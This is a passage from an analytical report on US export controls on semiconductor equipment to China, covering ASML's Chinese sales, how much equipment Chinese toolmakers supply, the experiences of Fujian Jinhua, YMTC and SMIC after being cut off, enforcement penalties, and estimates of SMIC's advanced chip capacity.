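CSIS considers stockpiling the most likely reason for the growth in Chinese revenue. US officials had said since 2022 that they would update the controls every year, so a fab that expected to need a machine in 2026 had good reason to buy it in 2023. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought. A month later, a Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. CSIS infers from these remarks that many machines had not yet been installed. The suppliers are well placed to know, since their own engineers often install the machines, but the remarks do not show how many were idle.

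Stockpiling isn't the only possible explanation for the sales, because China was also building many new fabs. The accounts don't show whether a machine went to a new production line or a warehouse. But if stockpiling was the main cause, sales should drop sharply once fabs have all the spare machines they want.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, forecast such a drop in October 2025, saying that Chinese sales would "decline significantly" in 2026, as Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025) reported. The next table compares that forecast with later figures. The shares for 2024 and 2025 come from Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*, those for 2026 come from the company, and the amounts in euros are calculated from ASML's sales or its forecasts.

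| Year | China's share | Share of | Implied revenue from China, € billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 41% | machine sales | 8.9 |
| 2025 | 33% | machine sales | 8.1 |
| 2026, as forecast in January | about 20% | all sales | 6.8–7.8 |
| 2026, as forecast in July | about 20% | all sales | 8.6–9.0 |

China's share of ASML's sales has roughly halved, but revenue from China has changed far less. The first two rows leave out servicing and upgrades, so ASML's total Chinese revenue has probably fallen somewhat more than the table suggests. (ASML's quarterly breakdown by region is in money, although Tom's Hardware describes the 41% as a share of machines.) The share fell mostly because the AI boom raised sales everywhere else. In January, ASML forecast total sales of €34–39 billion. By July, it had raised the forecast to €43–45 billion and left China's expected share unchanged (ASML, 2026), which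 added about €1.5 billion to the implied Chinese revenue. Dassen said the extra Chinese demand came mainly from makers of logic chips serving the domestic market.

ASML had underestimated Chinese demand in 2025 too. That July it forecast that China would account for about 25% of the year's revenue (Caixin Global, 2026), and it later called its Chinese DUV business stronger than anticipated. Quarterly figures vary too much to judge such forecasts by. China's share was 27% in the second quarter of 2025 (TrendForce), 42% in the third (Taipei Times, 2025) and 36% in the fourth.

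If Chinese fabs had mainly been stockpiling equipment, they should have cut their orders more than this by 2026. Stockpiling probably explains the timing of the surge in 2023 and 2024 better than its full size, and new fab construction must account for much of the rest. In October 2026, Fouquet told investors that fab construction would support Chinese demand in 2027 and beyond, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). A second rush is also possible, since the MATCH Act debate gave fabs a new reason to buy early.

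ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, 9.2% more than in 2024, while its dependence on China was falling. This is relevant to a common objection to the controls, that suppliers need Chinese revenue to fund the research that keeps them ahead. However, the AI boom made the increase easy to fund, and a company that lost Chinese customers during a slump might have to choose between protecting its profits and maintaining its research.

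### How much equipment Chinese companies supply

The localisation share is the part of a country's chipmaking equipment that comes from domestic makers. Published figures for China range from under 10% to 35% within three years, partly because they measure different things.

| Year | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2022 controls | 10–15% | China's equipment market |
| 2023 | 9.6% | Purchases by all customers operating in China |
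| 2023 | 15% | China's equipment market, estimated by Sanford Bernstein |
| 2024 | 25% | Installed machines |
| 2025 | 23% | Chinese companies' spending on new equipment |
| 2025 | 35% | Installed machines |

The figure for the years before the controls comes from CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The 9.6% comes from the CSIS study of supplier revenue, which also reports the estimate by the equity research firm Sanford Bernstein. That study's figures for installed machines and for 2025 come from the Chinese analysts Jiwei.

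The gap between 9.6% and 15% could come from several choices. One is whether to count foreign-owned fabs in China. If they made up a fifth of all purchases and bought no Chinese machines, leaving them out would raise 9.6% to 12%. Another is which toolmakers to include. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography company, doesn't publish the accounts that CSIS needed for its research figures, and neither do Huawei's equipment subsidiaries. CSIS warns that none of its data would capture machines that Huawei makes for its own secret network of fabs. The same problem applies to SiCarrier, a state-backed toolmaker in Shenzhen with close ties to Huawei. These omissions make the domestic share look too low, perhaps especially for advanced tools. Including all the revenue of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, makes the share look too high, because about 18% of that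 revenue comes from battery and solar businesses.

Measured by spending, the domestic share probably rose from 10–15% in 2023 to a little over 20% in 2025. The exact rise is uncertain because the 2025 figure counts only Chinese companies' purchases.

The figures for installed machines are harder to believe if they count every machine in China's fabs. Suppose the fabs had 100 machines at the end of 2024, 25 of them Chinese, and added 20 during 2025. For the Chinese share to reach 35%, or 42 of 120 machines, 17 of the 20 new ones would have to be Chinese. Those 17 would account for only 23% of the year's spending, so the average foreign machine would cost about 19 times as much as the average Chinese one. If the 35% instead covers only machines installed during 2025, the average foreign machine would need to cost just 1.8 times as much. This second reading seems far more plausible, and it would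 mean that most of the older machines in Chinese fabs are still foreign.

The CSIS article on localisation presents the rise from 25% to 35% as market share and concludes that China has beaten its 2025 target of 30%. But according to the CSIS study of supplier revenue, that target was for equipment used at the 20–14 nm nodes. A figure for all nodes can't show whether China met it, and the localisation article attributes recent gains mostly to tools for mature nodes.

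### Machine by machine

Chinese companies have gained most in etching, polishing and some kinds of deposition. CSET measured their shares of world sales using revenue that toolmakers reported to TechInsights.

| Machine | Gain from 2019 to 2024, percentage points | Chinese share of world sales, 2024 | Main Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 9 | 11% | Naura, AMEC |
| Polishing | 8 | 11% in 2023 | Hwatsing |
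| Physical vapour deposition | 9 | 10% | Naura |
| Chemical vapour deposition | 6 | 7% | Piotech, Naura |
| Atomic layer deposition | none | under 1% | |
| Lithography | almost none | 4% of i-line machines | SMEE |

Atomic layer deposition builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, and the most advanced nodes depend on it. The i-line machines in the last row use light of a longer wavelength than DUV machines do, and print the coarser patterns of older chips. Chinese companies are therefore weakest in the tools that matter most for AI chips.

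CSET's data don't record where each sale took place, but Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home. The CSIS study of supplier revenue put them at 3.2% of world sales and 9.6% of purchases in China, which is consistent with China buying about a third of the world's tools by value. If that proportion held in 2024, an 11% world share in dry etching would equal about a third of Chinese purchases, and CSET's 7% for all deposition would equal about a fifth. The CSIS article on localisation gives domestic makers 40% of the Chinese market in both etching and thin-film deposition. Another year of growth could explain the etching figure, but the deposition share would have had to double, so the 40% may be a share of machines rather than of spending, or cover only the simpler types.

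These market shares don't measure how well the machines work. A fab that can't buy its first choice may accept a Chinese machine that processes fewer wafers an hour or ruins more of them, and that sale still adds to the Chinese share. Chinese tools do show signs of improvement at older nodes. Naura reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines, and industry sources told CSIS that Chinese tools had become more competitive with the leading suppliers' older models. Yield and downtime data from fabs that run Chinese and foreign machines side by side would be better evidence, but chipmakers have little reason to publish it.

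A Chinese breakthrough would matter most in lithography, and reports of one appeared in July 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-backed company, had begun to produce immersion DUV machines for major Chinese chipmakers. The company was founded in August 2023 and has registered capital of about $1 billion (Li, *China's DUV shock*, 2026). It planned to make five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*). Accounts differ on its progress. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the first five machines have already been delivered and are being tested at 28 nm.

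ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and is looking into raising capacity by 30% in 2027. The increase would be almost twice Aishengna's planned output. Even if Aishengna's machines passed tests at 28 nm, that wouldn't make them precise enough for the multiple patterning that 7 nm chips need. Still, ASML's shares fell by about 10% in two days. JPMorgan's analysts expected limited damage even in the medium term, but saw a greater long-term risk to ASML's Chinese revenue.

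### Whether the controls sped up Chinese toolmaking

China wanted its own chipmaking equipment long before the United States restricted sales. A national science plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology in 2006. In September 2015 a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, the government's programme for advanced manufacturing, set targets for equipment:

- domestic makers to supply half of the equipment for the 90–32 nm nodes before 2020
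- domestic makers to supply 30% of the equipment for the 20–14 nm nodes before 2025
- domestic production of immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030

China has backed its targets with public money. The CSIS article on localisation cites an estimate of $150 billion in public funding for the chip industry since 2014. AMEC, which makes etching and deposition tools, received an investment from the national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. According to CSET, the Big Fund's third phase should add more than $47 billion across the industry, with lithography a priority.

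The CSIS study of supplier revenue uses this history to argue against the simple story that the controls created a rival industry. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 and has grown somewhat more slowly since 2021. China also came to dominate the manufacture of solar cells and the machines that make them without US controls on that equipment. CSIS concludes that technical difficulty predicts China's progress in each part of the chip industry better than export controls do.

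The solar comparison shows that China can build an equipment industry without export controls, but it doesn't show how fast China would have built this one. State money had also failed to overcome Chinese fabs' reluctance to use Chinese machines. A new tool can spoil wafers worth far more than the fab saves on its lower price. Yet the toolmaker needs results from a working fab to improve the tool, and ASML took two decades to refine its DUV machines this way. As long as fabs could buy the best foreign tools, they had little reason to help domestic suppliers improve theirs.

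Fear of losing foreign supply gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to replace foreign equipment. In April 2018 the United States cut off sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. The memory maker YMTC began replacing American equipment the next year, in a campaign that involved more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers, according to Nikkei Asia reporting cited by CSIS. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, so it was reacting to controls it expected. Repealing a particular rule therefore might not win such customers back.

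Hwatsing's history fits both explanations. Tsinghua University's holding company and the city of Tianjin set it up in 2013 to develop research that had begun in 2000, so the controls can't explain why it exists. But China's share of the world market for polishing machines rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, just after the October 2022 rule. SMIC, YMTC and CXMT now use Hwatsing's machines, which helps the company improve them. The fabs' new willingness to buy these machines may have helped Hwatsing more than another subsidy would have.

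The overall localisation share supports this account less well, because it was about the same in 2023 as before the controls. But imports rose by 21% that year, so domestic toolmakers had to increase their sales at about the same rate to keep their share. CSIS suggests that the rush for foreign machines may have held back demand for domestic ones for a time. If so, the threat of controls helped ASML and Applied Materials first and Naura later.

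By 2025 fabs had other reasons to buy Chinese equipment. Joanne Chiang, an analyst at TrendForce, says in Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) that authorities require new fabs to use a minimum share of domestic equipment before granting construction permits. The CSIS article on localisation mentions reports that the government told companies to buy domestic chips and equipment even when foreign ones were better. Neither account gives the threshold or identifies a published rule, so it is hard to tell how strictly officials enforce it. Some American suppliers told CSIS that their Chinese sales were growing much more slowly than they would have if fabs weren't designing out US equipment. Another reason, which has little to do with policy, is that the AI boom has made foreign machines scarce. Most of China's eight main toolmakers increased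 their sales by between 13.8% and 69% in the first half of 2026.

Controls also hinder Chinese toolmakers directly, by denying them American parts and expertise. CSIS says this may be one reason their research spending has grown more slowly. It suggests that the controls of 2018–2020 did more to encourage them, because those controls raised demand for domestic tools without restricting what went into the tools. Growth normally slows as a young industry gets larger, so the data can't confirm CSIS's explanation.

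China's 2015 targets roughly show what it planned to achieve without controls, and its toolmakers are behind schedule. Immersion DUV production began at least a year and a half late. CSIS described Chinese equipment sales in 2023 as almost exclusively for older nodes, so the 20–14 nm target was probably missed. Official targets are often optimistic, so missing them doesn't show that the controls caused the delay. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that the controls pushed China ahead of its own schedule.

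Claims about lithography also deserve caution because of who makes them. In October 2026 Dassen warned that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. At about the same time, Fouquet said that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress and lacked drive, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The first statement suits a company lobbying against new restrictions, and the second suits one reassuring its investors. Both can be true, because fabs that can still buy ASML's immersion machines have little reason to buy weaker Chinese ones. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that US controls had already "created a business case for Chinese lithography".

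Domestic tools can increase the supply of AI chips even if they aren't good enough to make those chips themselves. If a chipmaker equips its new 28 nm lines with Chinese machines, it can keep more of its imported general-purpose machines for advanced production. CSIS thinks Chinese companies are probably trying to do this. Purchases of Chinese tools for an older node could therefore also free capacity at a newer one.

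## What happened to chipmakers that were cut off

Company histories can show what happens inside a fab when its suppliers leave, which national totals can't. They record, in order, what the suppliers withheld, which work stopped, and how long the fab took to find a replacement. Three Chinese chipmakers have lost suppliers under different terms. Fujian Jinhua, which makes DRAM, went on the Entity List in October 2018, SMIC in December 2020, and YMTC in December 2022.

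### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua started in 2016 as one of three companies meant to become China's national champions in chipmaking. By autumn 2018 its $6 billion plant in the south-eastern city of Jinjiang had a pilot line making 5,000 usable wafers a month and was within months of a deadline to start full production of about 60,000, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). Jinhua depended on UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, to develop its DRAM process, and UMC sent about 300 engineers to help run the plant.

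From 30 October 2018, suppliers needed a licence to send Fujian Jinhua anything under US jurisdiction, and officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018) argued that output from Jinhua's new plant threatened the long-term viability of the American companies that supply memory for military systems. Within days, the Justice Department charged Jinhua and UMC with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Micron.

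Applied Materials' staff left Jinhua's plant on the day the export controls were announced. KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers, and ASML pulled out within days, abandoning work on a second production line. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua on 31 October. Naura was still delivering machines in November, but they couldn't replace ASML's lithography machines or UMC's experience in making DRAM. Early in 2019 the newspaper BusinessDay reported that more than 200 of UMC's engineers had gone home and that Jinhua was running out of imported materials and would have to stop production by March.

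Jinhua collapsed so quickly after the US export ban and criminal charges that it is hard to blame anything else. The ban explains why the toolmakers left and materials ran short, but the criminal case probably did more to drive out the Taiwanese engineers. Some left as soon as the charges became public, and a US official told BusinessDay that they seemed to fear the legal risk of working there. An export ban without a prosecution might therefore have done less damage.

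A US judge found Jinhua not guilty in February 2024, according to *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, a Bloomberg report in Air Freight News. UMC had pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. By the verdict, Jinhua had spent more than five years on the Entity List, and it had argued that the listing threatened its existence. The leading association of chip companies warned in 2023 that Jinhua had become part of a secret network of fabs around Huawei, according to the same report. If that is right, Huawei may have provided money or expertise that Jinhua had lost in 2018.

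Jinhua is making memory again. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory makers are dumping DDR4 memory on the market* describes it as increasing production of DDR4, an older type of DRAM, and selling it for about half the price South Korean makers charged. TechInsights' *JHICC CA4S8G16V 25nm 8Gb DDR4 DRAM Array Process Analysis* (2025) examined one of these chips and identified a 25 nm process, coarser than the 18 nm threshold BIS set for advanced DRAM in 2022. Jinhua seems to have taken about five years or more to reach large-scale production, and by then its South Korean competitors were moving to newer memory. Neither source identifies the machines Jinhua used, so its recovery isn't evidence that Chinese tools had replaced foreign ones.

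### YMTC

YMTC had more warning and began looking for alternatives to American suppliers in 2019. Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war* reported that the campaign involved 800 people, which YMTC denied, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* series. Nikkei Asia's sources describe an audit that traced parts down to the screws and scored each supplier for geopolitical risk, rating American parts the riskiest. They also say that YMTC and other Chinese chipmakers used a jointly owned warehouse to store parts they feared losing access to.

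However large the campaign was, it had replaced few of YMTC's machines by the time the controls arrived. In September 2020, YMTC vice president Zheng Jiuli said that more than 80% of the company's equipment came from the United States and Japan (The Star, *China's top memory chipmaker can't wean itself off US for now*, 2020). Chinese companies supplied 21% of the etching equipment and 10% of the deposition equipment that YMTC bought in 2021, while Lam Research alone supplied 46% of the etching equipment (Fuller, 2023). YMTC had also kept building production lines with American tools. Its head start consisted mainly of spare parts, contacts with Chinese suppliers and a good idea of what it would lack.

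Lam Research suspended equipment and services to customers in mainland China after the October 2022 rule. YMTC responded by asking Chinese toolmakers to develop replacements for important parts in its existing Lam machines, according to another South China Morning Post report. In December 2022, BIS put YMTC on the Entity List, alleging that it had supplied Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. *Tech war* cites a source who said YMTC might postpone its second fab. A UBS analyst expected it to be very difficult for China's memory industry to keep functioning.

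State-backed investors then put $7 billion into YMTC, and the company placed large orders with Naura and other Chinese toolmakers, according to Che and Cao's *Tech war*. By September 2024 YMTC had introduced a new generation of its chip design, although TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) noted that the company still relied on important tools from ASML and Lam Research. TechInsights took apart one of the new chips and concluded that YMTC had made it with at least some Chinese equipment. The chip was smaller and simpler than TechInsights expected, which it interpreted as a way to cope with lower yield. That is plausible because small dies lose less to defects, but TechInsights inferred the low yield from the design rather than measuring it.

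The only figure for lost output comes from a weak source, the defence forum discussion *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, which reproduces a press report. According to that report, the second fab had cut its output to 40,000–50,000 wafers a month, at most half of the 100,000 YMTC had planned. If so, YMTC has since made up the loss. DigiTimes reported that YMTC's two fabs together produced 200,000 wafers a month by April 2026. In the second quarter of 2026 the company had 14% of world NAND shipments, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Counterpoint Research figures in China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026).

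Despite this recovery, YMTC may still be smaller than it would have been without the controls. In 2021, TrendForce expected its share to rise from 3.8% that year to 6.7% in 2022. If it had then gained another 2.9 points each year, its share would have reached about 18% by mid-2026, four points above its actual share. This straight-line projection is crude, since growth usually gets harder as a company takes customers from larger rivals.

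YMTC's third fab, which it planned to open in late 2026, is better evidence of substitution. More than half of its equipment is Chinese, including machines used to stack the chip's layers. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* presents this as meeting an unwritten rule that domestic suppliers must supply at least half the equipment in new Chinese fabs. Nikkei Asia's sources described a similar understanding in 2021, with a 30% threshold. Government pressure may therefore account for some of the Chinese machines in the new fab.

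Replacing the restricted tools was also easier because YMTC makes NAND memory. NAND makers add capacity by stacking more layers, which depends mainly on etching and deposition, the areas where Chinese toolmakers have gained most. According to Fuller, older immersion machines are good enough for the lithography. YMTC could therefore make competitive chips without solving the lithography problem that holds back Chinese logic fabs.

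### SMIC and the argument about loose licensing

SMIC never lost its suppliers the way Jinhua did. When the US added SMIC to the Entity List in 2020, it presumed denial of export licences only for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nm or below, and the company already had several working fabs. SMIC kept buying foreign machines and later made the 7 nm processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, which went on sale at the end of August 2023. Many people took the phone as proof that China had overcome the controls.

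That November, Fuller argued that SMIC could make the chip because of foreign equipment and loose American licensing. A source close to American toolmakers had told him that BIS approved licences widely after October 2022, with little regard for its own technical standards. He also compared what different Chinese fabs were buying, and the next table adds up his figures for individual suppliers. Hua Hong and GTA are contract chipmakers that mostly use older nodes.

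| Buyer and period | Chinese share of etching purchases | Chinese share of deposition purchases |
|---|---|---|
| GTA, January–October 2022 | 87% | 53% |
| Hua Hong, January–October 2022 | 38% | 14% |
| YMTC, 2021 | 21% | 10% |

Chinese machines were common in the production of older chips but scarce for advanced ones. Fuller found almost no sales of Chinese lithography or inspection tools for demanding tasks. The figures do not include SMIC, but it seems unlikely that it could have relied on Chinese tools for 7 nm when YMTC and Hua Hong could not yet do so for easier work.

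The evidence on licensing is weaker, because it relies heavily on one anonymous source and the timing doesn't quite fit. Advanced wafers take 14 to 20 weeks to process, so SMIC must have started the first chips for the phone by about April 2023. By Fuller's own account, the major American toolmakers' sales to China fell for most of the three quarters after the October 2022 rule and surged only in the third quarter of 2023. Most of the imported machines SMIC used for those first chips had therefore probably arrived earlier, under the narrow wording of the 2020 listing. SMIC may have been able to make the chip more because the rules were loose than because strict rules were loosely enforced.

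Fuller also thought that some supplies had reached SMIC's advanced fab outside the licensing system. Later official findings support this, though they cover only part of the trade.

### What officials later established about shipments

In the first four months of 2026 BIS announced a series of penalties, almost all for sending goods to SMIC. The largest by far was a $252 million settlement in February with Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. It was the second-largest penalty in the agency's history. BIS had told Applied Materials in September 2020 that it needed a licence to sell certain items to SMIC. The company feared that waiting for one could cost it $1 billion of business a year, and without a licence it supplied SMIC with ion implanters, which fire ions into silicon. BIS said the company had wrongly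 concluded that its rules did not apply to those machines.

The fine gives a rough idea of what the shipments were worth. US law generally caps a civil penalty for an export violation at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. If BIS charged each shipment once, the machines were worth at least about $126 million. The violation was serious, but $126 million would buy only 1–2% of the equipment in a new advanced fab.

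The other cases were much smaller. In January the German engineering company Exyte paid $1.5 million over its Chinese subsidiary's dealings with SMIC. Solventum, an American health-care company, and Coastal PVA Technology of California settled in March and April for a little over $1.5 million each. The controls covered even ordinary goods, such as the brushes Coastal sold to SMIC, which fabs can use in chipmaking. A senior Coastal executive told BIS that the company had not known it needed a licence.

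Lawful sales were probably far larger than these violations. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of the toolmakers' sales. McGuire (2025) summarizes its main findings in congressional testimony, *Protecting the Foundation*. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who previously worked on export controls in the US government, supports tighter rules. The committee found that SMIC Beijing, YMTC and three other Chinese chipmakers under comprehensive US controls were among the 30 largest customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker from 2022 to 2024. This makes it hard to describe SMIC Beijing or YMTC as cut off, although the ranking doesn't show how much equipment they bought after the October 2022 rule and the YMTC listing, because it also covers most of a year before them.

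The committee also found that, from 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese organisations that American companies could not supply, while their total revenue from China grew by 50%. This is more direct evidence of supplier switching than the trade regressions provide, because it concerns the restricted buyers themselves. But some of the increase must reflect the rush to buy before further controls.

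### How Fuller's argument has held up

Chinese machines still appear to be a minority in SMIC's newer fabs. 3DTested's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions*, a less reliable source, puts the domestic share of equipment at 22% and 18% in two of them. SMIC describes these fabs as 28 nm plants, where Chinese tools should be easier to use than at 7 nm. Fuller's claim that replacing foreign tools with Chinese ones did not drive SMIC's progress therefore looks right.

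American licensing explains less of what has happened since. According to McGuire, SMIC South, which runs China's largest 7 nm line, is completely cut off from US technology. Some other SMIC units have milder licence terms. SMIC South has still expanded and improved its yield with Dutch and Japanese machines, parts and engineers. The committee also found that American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted fabs in the three months after the December 2024 rules. If SMIC had depended mainly on generous American licences, its advanced production should have suffered by now. Fuller's argument is stronger if it covers decisions by the Dutch and Japanese governments as well as by BIS.

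Fuller predicted that under strict controls with no servicing, SMIC's machines would wear out until the company fell back from 7 nm to 14 nm. With some licensing, he thought it could maintain its 7 nm production and expand it somewhat. Events have been closer to the second forecast, but they don't disprove the first, because foreign engineers never stopped servicing SMIC's machines. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help, but no one has tested that yet.

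Fuller's forecast for YMTC failed. He believed BIS had treated YMTC much more strictly than SMIC, and expected its progress to stall if the restrictions held. CSIS likewise wrote that US controls had reversed Chinese progress in NAND, though it was unsure how long the setback would last. YMTC has since doubled its expected 2022 market share. Continued purchases of foreign machines may have helped, but a third fab with mostly Chinese equipment suggests Fuller underestimated how quickly domestic toolmakers could supply equipment for making NAND.

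### Why one company stopped and the others did not

The three companies differed in several ways at once.

| | Jinhua | SMIC | YMTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production when listed | Pilot line | Several working fabs | Large fab, running since 2019 |
| US licence terms | Denial presumed for all items | Denial presumed only for 10 nm and below at first | Strict |
| Source of its process | UMC | Mainly in-house | Mainly in-house |
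| Foreign engineers | Left within days or months | Dutch and Japanese engineers stayed | Lam Research suspended service |
| Setback | About five years or more | No stoppage, slower progress | Expansion slowed, then recovered |

State support does not explain the difference, because Jinhua had the backing of Fujian province, a place in the national five-year plan and a local government that built an industrial park around its fab. Jinhua could not use state money to bring back the engineers who had left or to persuade suppliers to break US law.

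How much a cutoff hurt a chipmaker probably depended heavily on when it came. Jinhua had only a twelfth of its planned output when its suppliers left, and too little experience to reach the rest without them. SMIC and YMTC already had fabs full of working machines and staff who knew how to run them. A ban on new equipment slows the growth of such a fab, but stops production only if the fab also runs out of parts, materials or people who can repair the machines. Equipment controls therefore probably do the most harm to a company that has built its fab but not yet installed most of its machines.

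The behaviour of companies outside the United States was probably just as important. ASML left Jinhua within days, although the ban was American. Dutch and Japanese companies have kept their engineers at SMIC. If they had left in 2020, SMIC might have fared more like Jinhua, even though it had more machines.

Three cases are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed. Jinhua was the least established of the three when it was listed, had the strictest terms, lost the most engineers and faced a criminal trial, so any one of these could account for much of its collapse. The licence terms also depended on the company. SMIC was a large customer whose loss would have hurt American toolmakers, which may be one reason its terms were milder. In that case, its size would explain both the licences and the recovery.

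Analysts write about Jinhua, YMTC and SMIC because something dramatic happened to them. A Chinese investor who watched Jinhua fail and decided in 2019 not to build a memory fab would have left no case to study. The recoveries of Jinhua and YMTC are also weak evidence about AI processors, since Jinhua makes old DRAM and YMTC makes storage chips. Of the three, only SMIC makes AI processors, and the United States did not try to cut it off completely until its 7 nm line was already running.

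## Estimates of how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make

SMIC reports its revenue and total output, but it doesn't publish how many 7 nm wafers it makes or how many of the chips on them work. Analysts estimate both by taking finished products apart, counting the machines that fabs have bought, studying satellite images of building sites and talking to people in the industry.

Taking a chip apart gives the firmest evidence, because any well-equipped laboratory can buy the same product and check the result. It proves that a fab can make working chips on a certain process, but it can't show how many chips failed, since only those that pass testing are sold. Satellite images show when a fab is built and how large it is, but not which machines are inside. People in the industry may know the output, but reporters seldom name them, and it is often unclear which production lines their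 figures cover.

### What teardowns show about SMIC's process

In a teardown, engineers slice through the chip and photograph the cut under an electron microscope. The main measurements in TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* are the spacing of the fins that form the transistors, the gates that switch them, and the wires in each layer. These distances indicate how the fab printed each layer. For example, a pattern that repeats every 32 nm is far too fine to print with a single immersion DUV exposure.

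In September 2023 TechInsights found that SMIC had made the 7 nm processor in Huawei's new phone, as Hutcheson recounts in *The Chip Insider*. SMIC's N+2 process reportedly closely copies TSMC's N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. The chip was a step back for Huawei, because TSMC had made Huawei's 2020 flagship processor at 5 nm.

SMIC's next version, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found it denser than N+2 but well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The research firm SemiAnalysis then took the same chip apart in its own laboratory and compared it with a phone chip made on N6, TSMC's improved 7 nm process (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, 2026). The next table gives the main measurements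 from that study, with two N+2 figures calculated from the percentage changes it reports. A standard cell is the small block of transistors that designers repeat across a chip.

| Measurement, nm | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a standard cell | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Distance between gates | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Distance between the finest wires | 40 | 32.5 | about 40 |

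SMIC's N+3 process has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. SMIC reached this density partly by placing the electrical contact directly above each transistor's gate instead of beside it, which makes the cell shorter. It also used quadruple patterning for the fins and the finest wires. The wires in the next two layers repeat every 38 and 40 nm, which is about the finest spacing double patterning can produce. None of the measured N6 wiring layers needs quadruple patterning.

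N+3's transistor density is 38% lower than that of the densest version of the process Intel uses for its newest processors. N+3's finest wires are closer together than Intel's, which repeat every 36 nm, but SemiAnalysis points out that this comparison is misleading because those wires only make connections inside a cell. TSMC began making N6 chips in 2020, so SMIC was about five years behind in density, and it had still not matched the 5 nm process that Huawei lost access to that year.

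SMIC is further behind in efficiency. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws 1 watt and performs 20% better on integer tests. Part of this gap comes from Huawei's core designs, which are several years older in style, rather than from SMIC's process. The physical measurements come from a handful of cuts through a phone chip of about 140 mm². A fab that can make such a chip may still struggle to make an AI processor several times as large.

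### Conflicting figures for capacity

Estimates of advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, which they call a conservative estimate. A few months later, TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cited Nikkei sources who put China's output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives a third set of figures, for a wider range of nodes.

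| Source | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei, cited by TrendForce | China, 7 nm and possibly 5 nm class | under 20,000 in early 2026; target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| Tom's Hardware | 22 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 |

The estimates most likely differ because the higher one includes lines that were not making 7 nm chips. Patel and colleagues describe their figures as covering only 7 nm and below, but they almost match the figures for 22 nm and below. Fabs use many of the same machines at 14 nm and 7 nm, so an analyst who estimates capacity by counting machines could easily include a 14 nm line in the 7 nm total.

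Capacity also differs from output. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC as a whole was using 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, so idle machines probably explain little of the gap. Production time explains more of it. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC. Chips finished in February 2026 would therefore have been started in about June 2025, when SMIC had fewer machines.

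Slow production also ties up more wafers and delays improvements in yield. A fab that finishes 20,000 wafers a month and takes eight months to make each one has 160,000 in progress at any time, compared with 60,000 at TSMC's pace. Engineers who change a step also wait longer to learn whether it worked. The eight-month estimate may include time spent waiting for packaging or memory, as well as time in the fab.

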